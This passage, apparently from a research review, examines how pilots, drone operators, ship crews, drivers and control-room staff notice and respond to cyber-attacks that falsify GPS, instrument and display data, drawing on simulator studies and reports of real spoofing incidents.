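The attacked pilots over Munich saw the needle swing, but Gontar and colleagues report that they did not consider a cyber-attack when trying to solve the problem. The students also noticed that their readings were wrong, but they thought of broken instruments. Noticing that something does not fit is different from diagnosing an attack, which means concluding that someone has falsified the data. Working out which reading to distrust is a third step between them.

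Professional crews show the same gap. Carroll, Rebensky and Sanchez (2020), in *Examining Pilot Response to Cybersecurity Events on the Flight Deck*, put 36 Boeing 737 pilots through seven simulated scenarios, one of which included a cyber event that made cockpit information sources conflict. Only one pilot suggested a cyber cause without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the cause could have been a cyber event, five said yes, 23 said no and eight were unsure. When asked how they could recognise an attack on their displays, pilots most often said they couldn't.

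Carroll, Rebensky and colleagues used a Boeing 737 simulator to study conflicts between approved cockpit systems and the tablet computers that pilots carry. Pilots detected and investigated the conflicts more often when the tablet's information was more closely integrated into the instrument panel.

A crew can fail to diagnose an attack and still handle it well. In June 2023 the French and Israeli civil aviation authorities, with Israel's cyber directorate and the airline ASL, published an experiment that simulated five attacks on a cargo flight from Lyon to Bergamo, with eight two-pilot crews (Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues, 2023, *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes*). The crews did not know the purpose of the session, although half of them had just read a briefing on cyber threats. One of the briefed crews mentioned cybersecurity once. No crew realised,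 during the flight or in the debriefing, that it had faced a series of attacks, but flight safety was never in doubt.

How well the crews coped depended on whether they had an alarm and a procedure. During the approach, the GPS position drifted by about 100 metres a minute, too slowly for the crews to notice until the navigation system warned of insufficient accuracy. The crews knew what that warning required and handled it correctly. They also dealt correctly with a false terrain alarm when they had the runway in sight, and neither response required them to know that someone had caused the problem.

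Crews handled the least dramatic attack worst. The fuel gauges showed more fuel than the aircraft carried, and the reading rose by 200 kilograms a minute. No alarm sounded, and crews have a checklist for losing fuel but not for gaining it. The report does not record any crew clearly identifying the problem or responding adequately. The false reading did no harm on this flight, but a crew diverting to another airport might have counted on fuel that wasn't there. With only eight crews and one attack of each kind, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the missing alarm from that of the unusual symptom, though both would make the problem harder to notice.

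Carroll and her colleagues conclude that pilots with no training in cyber events may do best to treat one like any other anomaly. Nyikos and colleagues likewise argue that pilots should not have to improvise a way to find out whether they are under attack. Both positions are persuasive where the safe response is the same for a fault and an attack, as it is when a navigation warning calls for abandoning an approach.

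The cause of a wrong reading matters when it changes which evidence a pilot can use. If the pilot over Munich blames the early swing on a faulty receiver and switches to a second one tuned to the same beacon, the second needle will repeat any error in the beacon's signal. A pilot who suspects the signal will choose a different beacon or ask for radar guidance. The pilot therefore needs to work out whether the receiver or the signal is wrong, but not whether a false signal comes from an attacker or a defect on the ground, since the same checks apply to both.

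Some crews now have far more practice with satellite interference than those in the experiments. According to the American broadcaster KEYT, Aleksi Kuosmanen, chief flight instructor at Finnair, described it in 2026 as a daily nuisance. He said most of the airline's southbound flights from Helsinki encounter it, and that dealing with it probably adds to the crew's workload. Such crews should be much quicker than the pilots of 2018 to suspect spoofing when a GPS position looks wrong. That familiarity may not help with a falsified beacon or fuel gauge. Crews who expect attacks may also blame one for an ambiguous problem that has another cause, a risk that Eymoz and colleagues raise about training.

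## Operators supervising unmanned vehicles under attack

The operator of an unmanned vehicle may be hundreds of miles away and, unlike a pilot who doubts the instruments, cannot look for the runway. The operator knows the vehicle only through the data it sends back, typically a symbol on a map, a camera picture and some readings. If an attacker falsifies the position, the symbol can keep moving along the planned route while the vehicle goes somewhere else. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes how GPS spoofing interfered with a mission by Customs and Border Protection drones near the US–Mexico border, and adds that stealthy spoofing is still hard to detect.

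Two American groups have tested what operators can do about such attacks. The University of Virginia, working with the US Air Force, gave operators an automatic attack detector called Sentinel. Duke University had operators check a drone's position themselves by comparing its camera picture with the map.

### A separate computer that looks for attacks

Sentinel is a small computer that engineers connect to the vehicle to detect behaviour that makes no sense. Barry Horowitz, who led the project, gives two examples in *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics. Sentinel can identify an attack when a waypoint (a point on the planned route) changes without a command from the pilot, or when the camera's movement doesn't match the command it received.

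In 2014 the team attacked a small research drone carrying Sentinel as it flew over Georgia. *Security Engineering Project* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015) reports that the attacks included a GPS "walk-off", in which false data gradually lead the aircraft away, and that Sentinel's protections worked. Some of the other attacks used malicious software inside the aircraft, which makes them hijackings rather than manipulated inputs, but the operator on the ground has much the same problem in both cases.

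The Virginia team also ran simulated attacks with active military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Sentinel detected each attack and suggested a remedy, such as restoring a waypoint or switching from GPS to inertial navigation, which works out the position from the vehicle's own movements and is less accurate. The pilots found the detection useful, but not all of them accepted the remedies. One would still have ended the mission because he or she feared that more of the attack was to come. Another wanted a cybersecurity expert on call. A third worried that the attacker might have compromised Sentinel itself and could use it to provoke a bad decision.

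The Sentinel prototype ran three versions of its software under three operating systems on circuit boards from three manufacturers, and compared their outputs to find a corrupted one. This makes Sentinel harder to attack, but a pilot cannot quickly confirm during a mission that this safeguard has worked.

### Attacks with and without an alert

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, applied suspicion theory to 32 Air Force officers. Each officer operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle through eight mission scenarios with help from a system called Sentinel. The researchers measured the officers' suspicion and how well each officer and Sentinel performed as a team, judged by how desirable the officer's decision was and how quickly the officer made it.

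| | Sentinel sends an alert | Sentinel stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Suspicion rises | Suspicion rises, and decisions are slower and more varied |
| **No attack** | The alert alone does not raise suspicion, and 95.3% of responses are highly desirable | An ordinary mission |

An alert alone did not make officers suspicious. In *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017) describe it as prompting a wider search for information, which can then lead to suspicion. A search that finds nothing odd leaves the officer with little to be uncertain about, but if the vehicle is under attack, the search may turn up something that doesn't fit. This agrees with suspicion theory, in which the thought of an enemy does not create suspicion unless there is also uncertainty.

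The officers handled false alarms much better than the pilots over Munich handled a false warning. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the Munich pilots had also lost radio contact, which was one way to check the warning. A false alarm probably does less harm to people who can investigate it.

The officers did worst when the vehicle was under attack and Sentinel gave no alert. In those cases, 17.2 percent of responses were less desirable and the researchers classed 21.9 percent as over-reliant. These percentages fit a total of 64 responses, two from each officer, of which 11 were less desirable and 14 over-reliant. If the two groups do not overlap, about two in five responses were poor. The officers had grown more suspicious and were seeking more information, so many of them evidently sensed that something was wrong but had not decided what to do.

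The percentage for false alarms also fits 64 responses, so each of the four combinations of attack and alert may have come up in two of the eight scenarios. If so, Sentinel sent an alert in half of the scenarios with an attack and half of those without, which gives a *d′* of 0 and means that its alerts gave no information about whether an attack was happening. An even split makes the four combinations easy to compare, but a detector this poor would not be worth installing. The officers probably could not have worked this out from only eight scenarios. With a good detector, an alert would itself be a reason to suspect an attack, and operators who had learned that the detector was good might well react differently.

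### Suspicion and poor performance

Across the experiment, more suspicion was associated with worse team performance. The correlation has at least two possible explanations other than suspicion harming operators, so it does not establish that they should be less suspicious.

The scenarios differed in difficulty. In a missed attack, the officer has contradictory data and no help, which makes a good decision harder and also makes a sensible person suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officers rate their suspicion at 2 and 4 out of 10 during a false alarm, and their decisions score 90 and 95. During a missed attack, they rate it at 6 and 8 and score 50 and 60. The more suspicious officer did better both times, yet the correlation between suspicion and score across the four results is about −0.8. To find out whether suspicion itself worsens decisions, researchers would have to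 compare officers within the same scenario, or make half of them suspicious beforehand and give everyone the same attack.

The scoring also matters because the team's performance was measured partly by speed. Suspicious operators pause to gather information, as the theory predicts, so suspicion could lower measured performance even if it improved the decision. In the 2017 paper, the performance score was strongly correlated with response time, and Gay suggests in his dissertation that suspicion may affect performance through time. The dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this means that suspicious officers answered faster, whereas in the 2019 paper the officers who faced missed attacks were both more suspicious and slower. The two results would be consistent if the dissertation's response-time measure was a score that gave more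 points for quick answers.

Suspicion may still do some harm, since an officer who is thinking up explanations has less attention for the vehicle. But the over-reliant responses to missed attacks came from officers who were not suspicious enough or did not act on their suspicion, and making them less suspicious would hardly have helped. Gay and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that Sentinel should help operators get through the suspicious phase quickly and reach the best decision.

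### Choosing a repair when the display is false

The next Virginia experiment gave the operator more to decide. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes the missions, in which a pilot uses one or two small drones to search enemy territory for injured troops. The attacker changes the drone's waypoints and may also falsify the display on the ground so that the pilot cannot see the drone leaving its course. Sentinel then offers possible repairs. For some, it predicts how much of the system will work afterwards and how many minutes the repair will take, with a margin of error for each prediction.

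An attack can create work well after the operator has recognised it. The pilot can reload the original flight plan, steer by hand, land the drone, call in another one, abandon the mission or ignore Sentinel. The pilot can also test whether the repair worked, which takes time while injured people are waiting but gives the pilot more confidence in the result.

SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report from the defence research centre that ran the project, hypothesises that a pilot and Sentinel together will choose better than either would alone. According to the report, practising in the simulator also helps pilots learn to stay suitably suspicious when no alert has come. In the 2019 experiment, officers who got no alert still noticed that something was wrong. But if an attacker falsified the display to show the drone on course, they would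 see nothing wrong on it and would need a source of information that the attacker had not altered.

### Comparing the camera with the map

Duke's researchers used the drone's camera to check its GPS position. In their simulator, the map shows where GPS places the drone, and the camera shows what is below it. If the map puts the drone over a coastline and the camera shows a motorway junction, the GPS position is false.

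Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each supervised several drones in two 18-minute sessions. They had to steer the drones around hazard areas and count the road intersections in the camera picture at each target. Occasionally, a drone under attack turned 30 to 60 degrees off course. Ten to 20 seconds later, a message warned the operator that it might have been hacked. Seven of the 15 warnings across the two sessions were false. The operator could steer the drone towards a distinctive place before deciding whether to override its controls and send it home.

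Operators recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false alarms. In 47 of the 72 sessions, they got at most one warning wrong after only a tutorial and a practice session. Twelve of the 36 participants lost at least one drone because they failed to recognise an attack. The researchers reported this as 17 percent of participants, but it is a third. They seem to have divided by the number of sessions instead.

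Before the operator's check, a warning meant a real attack 8 times in 15 (53 percent). At these rates, the chance of an attack rose to 85 percent if the operator judged that the drone was hacked and fell to 23 percent if the operator judged that it was safe. An operator's "safe" verdict therefore divided the odds of an attack by about 4, whereas a "clear" reading from the controller's radar in the earlier terrain example divided the odds of danger by 1,000. An independent check can be weak evidence even when the attack cannot affect it, because the person making the check can misread what they see.

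Warnings in real operations would probably be false more often. If only 1 in 100 were genuine and operators kept the same accuracy, they would send home about 20 unhacked drones for every hacked one. That would be worthwhile only if losing a drone were at least 20 times as bad as interrupting a mission.

The attacks were also fairly obvious. A drone that flies a kilometre at 30 to 60 degrees off its planned course ends up between half a kilometre and a kilometre from the position shown on the map. The warning told operators which drone to look at, so the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed the attack themselves. A gradual attack without a warning would be much harder to catch.

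### Landmarks, workload and the main task

In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), operators compared road patterns in 59 percent of 641 recorded attempts, changes of terrain such as coastlines in 24 percent, and distinctive buildings in 17 percent. They were wrong about 15 percent of the time with roads, 20 percent with terrain and 19 percent with buildings. Roads may be easier to compare, but operators chose their own landmarks, and those who chose roads may have had easier cases, such as an unusual junction below the vehicle.

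In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) studied how people went about the task. They fitted hidden Markov models, which infer the unobserved stages of a person's work from the sequence of recorded actions. Two strategies dominated, and neither was significantly better at detecting attacks. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but its result gives trainers no reason to insist on one strategy.

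In the busier session, operators had six drones and nine warnings instead of three drones and six warnings. Their detection of attacks did not measurably worsen, but damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4. If these are totals for all the drones, as the researchers' definition suggests, damage per drone rose from about 3.2 to 5.2. Operators under pressure seem to have put the security task ahead of steering, an effect that a study measuring only detection would have missed.

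Checking for attacks did not appear to affect the main task, counting intersections. People who spent longer checking, or did it better, counted about as accurately as the others. But every session contained warnings, so there is no record of how well the same people counted without them. People who spent more time counting tended to detect fewer attacks, though counting time accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in detection.

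Operators who took longer over a warning were also less likely to judge it correctly, and the Duke team suggests that earlier detection is better. As with the Virginia results, though, the delay may not have caused the mistakes, because a confusing scene takes longer to judge and produces more mistakes. Waiting should improve the evidence, since a hacked drone gets further from its supposed position every minute. Telling operators to decide faster could therefore make them less accurate.

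People with more video game experience detected more attacks. Stutts's (2020) Auburn University dissertation, *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, similarly found that people who did not play games did worse than both gamers and aviators. Participants of every background took longer to respond to cyber events. Task load affected their accuracy, unlike in the Duke experiment, but Stutts varied it differently, by having people either take part in controlling the aircraft or not.

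### Calculating when to ask for a check

When an attack sets off no warning, the operator has no reason to compare the camera with the map. Checking constantly would leave no time for the mission. Elfar and colleagues therefore wrote a program that jointly plans the drone's route and when to ask the operator for a check.

The map is a grid of ten squares by ten. At each step the drone moves to a neighbouring square, and the attacker can turn that move by 45 degrees, for example from north to north-east. The limit is 45 degrees on the assumption that automatic detectors would catch anything larger. After three steps north, the drone's computer places it three squares straight ahead, but it may be in any of seven squares in that row, up to three to the left or right. After four steps north, it may be in any of nine.

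Operators are more likely to notice the attack when the drone's real location looks different from its supposed one. The researchers showed people 100 pairs of locations and asked them to rate how similar each pair looked. They then trained a model to predict these ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks. If the drone is over streets that resemble the ones on the map, the operator will probably miss the attack. A good route therefore passes over places that look different from anywhere the attacker could divert the drone to.

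The program treats the flight as a game against the attacker. The attacker's actions are hidden from the drone, so its plan must not depend on them. To ensure this, the program fixes several of the drone's moves before working out the attacker's replies. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019) also applies this method to a drone under GPS spoofing. The program then looks for the route and the time for a check that give the best chance of avoiding the hazards, reaching the next checkpoint and locating the drone correctly, even against the most harmful replies. If the operator finds the true position, the calculation starts again from there; otherwise the drone flies on and the operator can try again.

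In the worked example, the drone had generally got closer to its target when a check came later, but the program could guarantee less accuracy. A check after six steps was a good compromise, because it added less distance to the route than checking slightly earlier or later and was nearly as accurate as a check after seven or eight. With four or fewer checks in total, the program could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack. Planning eight steps ahead took more than an hour and a half on a desktop computer, compared with about three seconds for three steps, so long plans would have to be ready before take-off.

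Participants compared pictures rather than flying missions with this schedule. They saw a picture of a target and two pictures of places where an attack might take the drone, one from the shortest route and one from the route that the program considered safest. They had to pick the one they were less likely to confuse with the target. Those who had enough time tended to pick the picture from the safest route, as the program predicted. Those who found the time too short most often chose the upper picture because they had not managed to inspect the lower one. A well-chosen route may therefore not help an operator who is in a hurry.

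The model leaves out that kind of difference. It assumes that an operator's chance of success depends on the two places but not on skill or workload, and does not change when the operator repeats the check. Someone who has misread a junction once may well misread it again, which would make a second look less useful than assumed. Elfar and colleagues also point out that the schedule will be of little use if operators do not trust it. An operator who has found nothing in ten checks may start to skip them, as people do with automation that has always worked.

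### An alert to judge or a check to perform

Sentinel gives operators a conclusion to judge, while the Duke method gives them a comparison to make. In practice, a warning also prompted each comparison by the Duke operators, and the Virginia officers could look for more information after an alert. The main difference is that the Duke operators knew exactly where to look for evidence that the attacker had not falsified.

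The results cannot show which approach works better, because the Virginia team graded how desirable decisions were, while the Duke team counted right and wrong verdicts. Trained officers may also behave differently from the young people in the Duke experiment. An alert takes none of the operator's time until it sounds, but officers in the Virginia experiment decided worst when it failed to sound. A scheduled check could catch an attack that the alert misses, but it takes up the operator's time on every mission, including the great majority without an attack.

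The camera is an independent check only if the attacker has not tampered with it. In the Georgia flight tests, the Virginia team took control of the camera's direction and falsified the data about where it was pointing. An operator using the Duke method could then find that the picture did not match the map and send home a drone whose GPS was working. Sentinel is designed to catch that attack by comparing the camera's movements with the pilot's commands. It would therefore make sense to use both, with Sentinel monitoring the camera and the operator using the camera to check the drone's position.

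Engineers are still working out how to present such information. The University of Michigan's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a project with the US Army that began in 2025, covers attacks on the sensors that driverless military vehicles use to perceive their surroundings. It aims to show operators the vehicle's condition and the available countermeasures along with the alert, which is close to what the pilots over Munich said they had lacked.

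## Simulator studies with ships' officers, drivers and control-room staff

A ship's officer who doubts the GPS position can look out of the window, take the bearing of a lighthouse and mark the position on a chart. A driver can watch the road. Control-room staff are more like remote drone operators, who lack such direct checks, because they know a plant almost entirely through its instruments. Most of the experiments in these three settings involve drivers, usually with attacks that are obvious when they happen. A few involve seafarers, and hardly any involve control-room staff.

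### A briefing before the Istanbul Strait

In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents*, Kurt, Farag and colleagues (2026) had 61 certificated seafarers take a ship through the Istanbul Strait in a full-bridge ship simulator. One group first received a briefing on cyber situational awareness, and the other a routine briefing. At a set time, the researchers spoofed the satellite position. They recorded the seafarers' eye movements and measured their brains' electrical activity through the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG).

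The group with the cyber briefing had higher vigilance on the EEG (p = 0.027) and lower stress and workload. They reported noticing unusual device behaviour more often and being more suspicious (p = 0.006 and 0.004). They cross-checked independent sources more and relied less on the main electronic display. They scored higher on an overall performance index (p < 0.001), and more of them completed the passage safely.

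These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation but do not directly measure the size of the differences. If the two groups were about equal in size and the researchers used an ordinary two-sided t-test, the vigilance result would be a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average seafarer with the cyber briefing would then have been more vigilant than about 72 percent of those without it.

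In the Virginia experiment on unmanned vehicles, more suspicious officers performed worse, but the scenarios differed in difficulty. In this study, everyone faced the same attack, and the more suspicious group performed better. Suspicion therefore does not necessarily harm performance, although the briefing may have helped mainly by telling people what to check.

The more suspicious group also had the lower workload, although suspicion theory predicts extra effort. Like the correctly warned pilots over Munich, they may have found the false reading easier to deal with because they already had a possible explanation for it.

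Every ship in the experiment received a false position, so the results do not show whether the briefing would also make officers doubt a correct one. That matters because false warnings seem to have led some of the Munich pilots into wrong turns. The seafarers also made only one passage, so it is unknown how long the briefing's benefit would last.

### Portuguese navy teams entering Lisbon

Castro (2022), in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, tested 42 members of the Portuguese navy under spoofing and jamming. Castro, Conceição and Campaniço Cavaleiro (2022) reported the same experiment in a conference paper. Kurt and colleagues later described their own study as, to their knowledge, the first to provide empirical evidence from seafarers exposed to cyber-attacks in a simulator, but the Portuguese experiment preceded it. Their study does include a comparison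 group and brain measurements, which the Portuguese experiment lacked.

Castro's participants were six navigation teams whose ships ranged from small patrol boats to corvettes. Each team followed a planned route into Lisbon, the port they knew best. GPS worked normally on the first leg. On the second, the electronic chart (ECDIS), which normally takes the ship's position from GPS, showed the ship 600 metres west of its true position. The researchers simulated jamming on the remaining legs.

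The teams had a good independent check in the *visual fix*. An officer takes compass bearings of two or more landmarks, and the ship is where the lines cross. A bearing that is wrong by 1 degree shifts its line by about 65 metres at a distance of 2 nautical miles. Visual fixes can therefore easily expose an error of 600 metres, but not one of a few tens of metres.

Three of the six teams noticed the spoofing immediately, and two more noticed within three minutes, after reporting the false position once. The sixth took nine minutes and reported the false position throughout the leg. At 10 knots, a ship covers about 930 metres in three minutes and 2.8 kilometres in nine. In an earlier trial with three groups of naval students, one group never noticed the spoofing.

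The attack was fairly noticeable, since the position jumped instead of drifting and several alarms sounded, some of which pointed to the satellite receiver or the position source. Even so, all the ECDIS operators reported only a general position error without mentioning the alarms, and five of the six did not use the alarms to find the cause. In some teams, colleagues assumed that the operator had made a mistake.

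Noticing the error did not ensure that a team relied on the right equipment afterwards. Several teams stopped trusting the GPS position but kept using data from the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions, although the attack affected the AIS data too. Every team had correctly identified AIS as dependent on satellite navigation in a questionnaire. Castro suggests that habit, or concentration on the immediate problem, kept them from using this knowledge. Distrusting only the affected functions, which Lee and See call functional specificity, thus seems to require more than knowing which functions are affected.

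Other teams became too distrustful, and some came to doubt the bridge equipment in general, including the radar. Several ECDIS operators used the chart system less or stopped using it. This was disuse, because despite the one false input they could have entered visual fixes and kept using the system without GPS.

The average distance from the planned route rose by 60 to 80 percent during the disruptions, but the distances were mostly small. Three teams kept to the route at least as well as before. One strayed as far as 830 yards and arrived ten minutes late. No team came close to a collision or grounding. Because the disruptions always came on the later legs, differences between the legs may explain part of the change.

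The two best teams kept the ECDIS operator at the chart, entered visual fixes throughout and completed more of the actions on the researchers' checklist, which the teams had not seen. Both had completed a full training plan two months earlier, while the average time since training for all six teams was more than two and a half years. Castro concludes that recent training contributes to success.

Training is a plausible explanation, but six teams provide little evidence for it. There are 15 ways to choose two teams from six, so the two best teams would also rank as the top two on any irrelevant factor about one time in 15. Castro compared the teams on more than a dozen factors, including time together, knowledge, trust, communication and workload, so a match or two could easily occur by chance. The best teams' actions are a more convincing explanation, because entering visual fixes gives the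 chart a position that spoofing cannot alter.

ECDIS operators in all six teams rated their trust in automation between 4 and 4.5 out of 5, and these ratings did not distinguish good teams from poor ones. Average workload was also similar, but the navigation officers of the two best teams reported the highest workload among the officers. Castro suggests that they concentrated harder on their own position-fixing. In the Istanbul study, however, the seafarers who performed better had a lower workload. A low workload rating during an attack can therefore mean either that an officer is coping well or that they have not done the necessary checks.

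### Ransomware in an automated car

In a conditionally automated car, the driver can do something else while the car drives itself but must be ready to take over. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, tested 38 people in a simulator of such a car, and 37 completed the study. Participants worked on a word-search puzzle on paper while the car drove along a motorway.

On one drive, a ransomware message appeared on the central screen as the car began to overtake. It contained the driver's name and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data that the ransomware had encrypted. On another drive, the displays did not show the turn signals as the car overtook. On a third, nothing went wrong. The automation drove equally well on all three drives and never issued a takeover request.

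Ransomware displays a message, so this experiment tests drivers' trust after a visible attack, not whether they can detect false data. The missing turn signals are closer to a hidden deception because no message drew attention to them, but they represented a screen failure, and the car still had correct data about the road.

No driver took over on the uneventful drive. Of the drivers with usable recordings, six of 32 took over after the missing turn signals and nine of 33 after the ransomware. According to the paper's abstract, drivers took over more often after the ransomware, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was better evidence of a difference in how many drivers returned to the puzzle, with 24 doing so after the ransomware and 32 after the missing signals (p = 0.017). Payre and colleagues treat returning to the puzzle as a sign of trust, but drivers who had not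 noticed the missing signals had no reason to stop working on it.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three drives. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022) appears to describe the same experiment, but reports that trust fell after both failures, especially the ransomware. The result may depend on which questions the researchers analysed. In the 2023 paper, drivers who took over reported less trust than those who did not. They gave these ratings after the drive, so low trust may have led them to take over, or taking over may have lowered their ratings.

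Taking over can itself be dangerous. One driver took control of a car that was driving normally and crashed about four seconds after the ransomware appeared. Drivers who took over also varied the steering more than the automation did, but this does not show that the attack made them drive worse, because people may steer less evenly than the automation under any conditions.

A conspicuous message can also distract a driver from the road. Ban and Jeon report in *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* that some drivers in Payre's study looked at the ransomware for more than 12 seconds. The car averaged roughly 61 miles per hour under automation, and at that speed it would travel about 330 metres in 12 seconds.

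### Changed routes, false messages and altered signs

Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, gave fifty people three rides in a simulated robotaxi to compare two attacks. On one ride, the taxi changed its route without authorisation or notice, and on another, ransomware locked the passenger's tablet. Ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5.

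| | Normal ride | Unannounced route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |

Trust was lower after both attacks, with no significant difference between them. An attack can therefore damage trust without displaying a ransom demand, provided that people notice its effects. However, the study did not include a ride with a harmless detour, so passengers might have reacted in much the same way to unannounced roadworks. They also sat in the passenger seat and only answered questionnaires, so the study does not show when a driver would take control.

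Ban and Jeon used false information that could have misled a driver. Their 45 participants each completed six trials in a highly automated car travelling at 55 miles per hour. In each trial, a message appeared on the central screen with a two-second beep. One message told the driver to slow down because an attacker had falsified the speed reading. Another asked the driver to confirm a destination that the attacker had changed.

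A third of the participants had no other task, a third typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game. Those with no other task pressed a pedal after 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 seconds for each of the other groups. They scored 84 out of 100 on questions about the traffic situation, while the other groups scored about 29 and 30. Their workload was 32 out of 100, compared with about 42 and 41 for the other groups.

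The results show how another task affects responses to an alert, but not whether drivers can identify false information. The researchers counted a pedal press the same way whether the driver was braking, acknowledging the message or rebooting the screen, so a driver who believed the false speed warning could get the same score as one who recognised the attack. The beep also alerted drivers that something had happened, so they did not have to notice it unaided.

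Drivers appear to have more trouble responding to silent manipulations. According to Ban and Jeon, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested false emergency sirens, falsified dashboard warnings and unintended lane changes in a simulated car with partial automation. Drivers who received visible and audible warnings braked sooner. When the manipulation was silent, drivers kept looking at other tasks for longer and intervened late or not at all.

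*Evaluating factors that impact situation awareness and takeover responses during cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) examined unexpected attacks on automated cars, including some that changed what the cars' sensors detected. Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes two of these attacks. In one, stickers partly covered a stop sign so that the car could not recognise it. In the other, a traffic light switched rapidly between red and green.

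These are manipulated inputs in the strict sense, but a person can usually still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a driver who is looking at the road has an excellent independent check. Ban and Jeon report that in a 2023 paper by Aliebrahimi and Miller, drivers who knew more about cyber security had better situational awareness and took over faster. Some drivers recognised the attack but did nothing, and pilots and ships' crews also sometimes failed to respond suitably after a correct diagnosis.

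In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether explanations help drivers facing such attacks. Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of attack.

Distrust may also outlast the attack. Ban and Jeon describe a 2024 experiment by Lim and colleagues in which trust remained lower even after a later drive without an attack. This finding goes further than the airline pilots' predictions that they would leave their warning systems off, but it concerns trust, not reliance.

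### Control rooms

There is very little evidence on how nuclear or power-grid operators respond to falsified readings. A pilot study in an Idaho simulator had only two operators. A study this small can help researchers try out a scenario, but it cannot establish how operators generally behave. Even if only 22 percent of all operators would notice an attack, both people in a two-person study would notice it about one time in 20.

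There is therefore no sound estimate of how often control-room staff detect false readings, how long they take or how their trust changes. In Muir and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators watched the automation more closely when they distrusted it, but watching a false display may reveal nothing. The rising fuel reading on the simulated cargo flight from Lyon, which no crew clearly identified, is a closer parallel, although pilots deal with fewer kinds of process readings than plant operators do.

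Plant operators can check a reading against others that are physically related to it. If water flows into a tank with a base of 10 square metres at 30 litres a second and out at 20, the level should rise by 6 centimetres a minute. If an attacker makes the level gauge show a constant value, the display will be 60 centimetres wrong after ten minutes and inconsistent with the flow readings.

An operator would notice this only by comparing the three readings, which appear among perhaps hundreds of others that look normal. If the attacker also makes the outflow meter show 30 litres a second, the readings agree and even an operator who compares them carefully will find nothing wrong. The operator would then need a separately wired gauge or a colleague to go and look at the tank, and some reason to check. The replay of normal readings at Natanz created a similar difficulty.

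### Time, independent checks and practice

The settings differ in how much time operators have, what they can check and which skills they have practised. The entries for control rooms are the least certain because few experiments have tested them.

| | Time to respond | Independent checks | Relevant practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship near the coast | Often minutes | Landmarks, radar, water depth | Fixing a position by hand |
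| Ship in open ocean | Usually longer | Few landmarks | Fixing a position by hand, with less to measure from |
| Automated car | Often seconds | View of the road | Ordinary driving, but few sudden takeovers |
| Control room | Seconds to hours, depending on the process | Separate gauges, staff on site | Drills for faults, which may assume true readings |

Independent position checks are easiest near shore, where a ship's crew has the least time to make them. Georgia Tech points out that a crew in the open ocean has few landmarks to check its position against, while near shore the depth changes quickly and there is almost no margin for error. The Portuguese teams had landmarks and a familiar port, so a crew far from land or in fog may not match their quick detection.

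Drivers have the least time to react. In Ban and Jeon's experiment, drivers with another task took 4.6 seconds to press a pedal, and at the speed used, a car travels about 110 metres in that time. Drivers can check the car's behaviour against the road almost instantly, but automation encourages them to look elsewhere. A ship's officer is already on watch, and comparing the chart with radar or landmarks can be part of the normal routine.

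The safest way to override automation also differs between these groups. A ship's crew can often slow down and navigate by hand. A driver can steer, although taking over suddenly may itself cause a crash. Control-room staff may have no equally simple fallback, because shutting down a plant or disconnecting part of a grid can be expensive and sometimes dangerous. They therefore need stronger evidence before acting, but may have to get it from the instruments they doubt.

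## Reports from real attacks: aircraft, ships and an enrichment plant

Volunteers in a simulator are in no danger and usually face only a few attacks. Airline crews who fly past conflict zones may receive false satellite signals every week, with passengers aboard, so their experience can show how repeated exposure affects people. Their experience is harder to interpret than an experiment because the evidence is mainly crew reports, surveys, controllers' records and accident investigations, and most of it exists only because somebody noticed a problem. There is also no comparison group of similar crews who flew the same routes without interference.

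### How one false position spreads through an aircraft

The fullest account of spoofing in airliners is the *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) from OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations. Over six weeks in the summer of 2024, about 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials collected what they knew about it.

A GPS receiver passes its position, speed and time to other equipment over a shared data connection, and at least 16 systems on a modern aircraft depend on GPS in some way. Crews cannot disconnect the receiver from all of them, so once it accepts a false signal, the error spreads to other systems.

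| System | Effect of the false data | What the crew may see |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation computer | It calculates a wrong position and may steer by it | The map shifts, or the aircraft turns off its route |
| Clock | It jumps to a wrong time or date | A wrong time, and failure of the link for written messages to controllers |
| Look-ahead terrain alarm | It compares a false position and height with its stored map | "Pull up!" far above any mountain |
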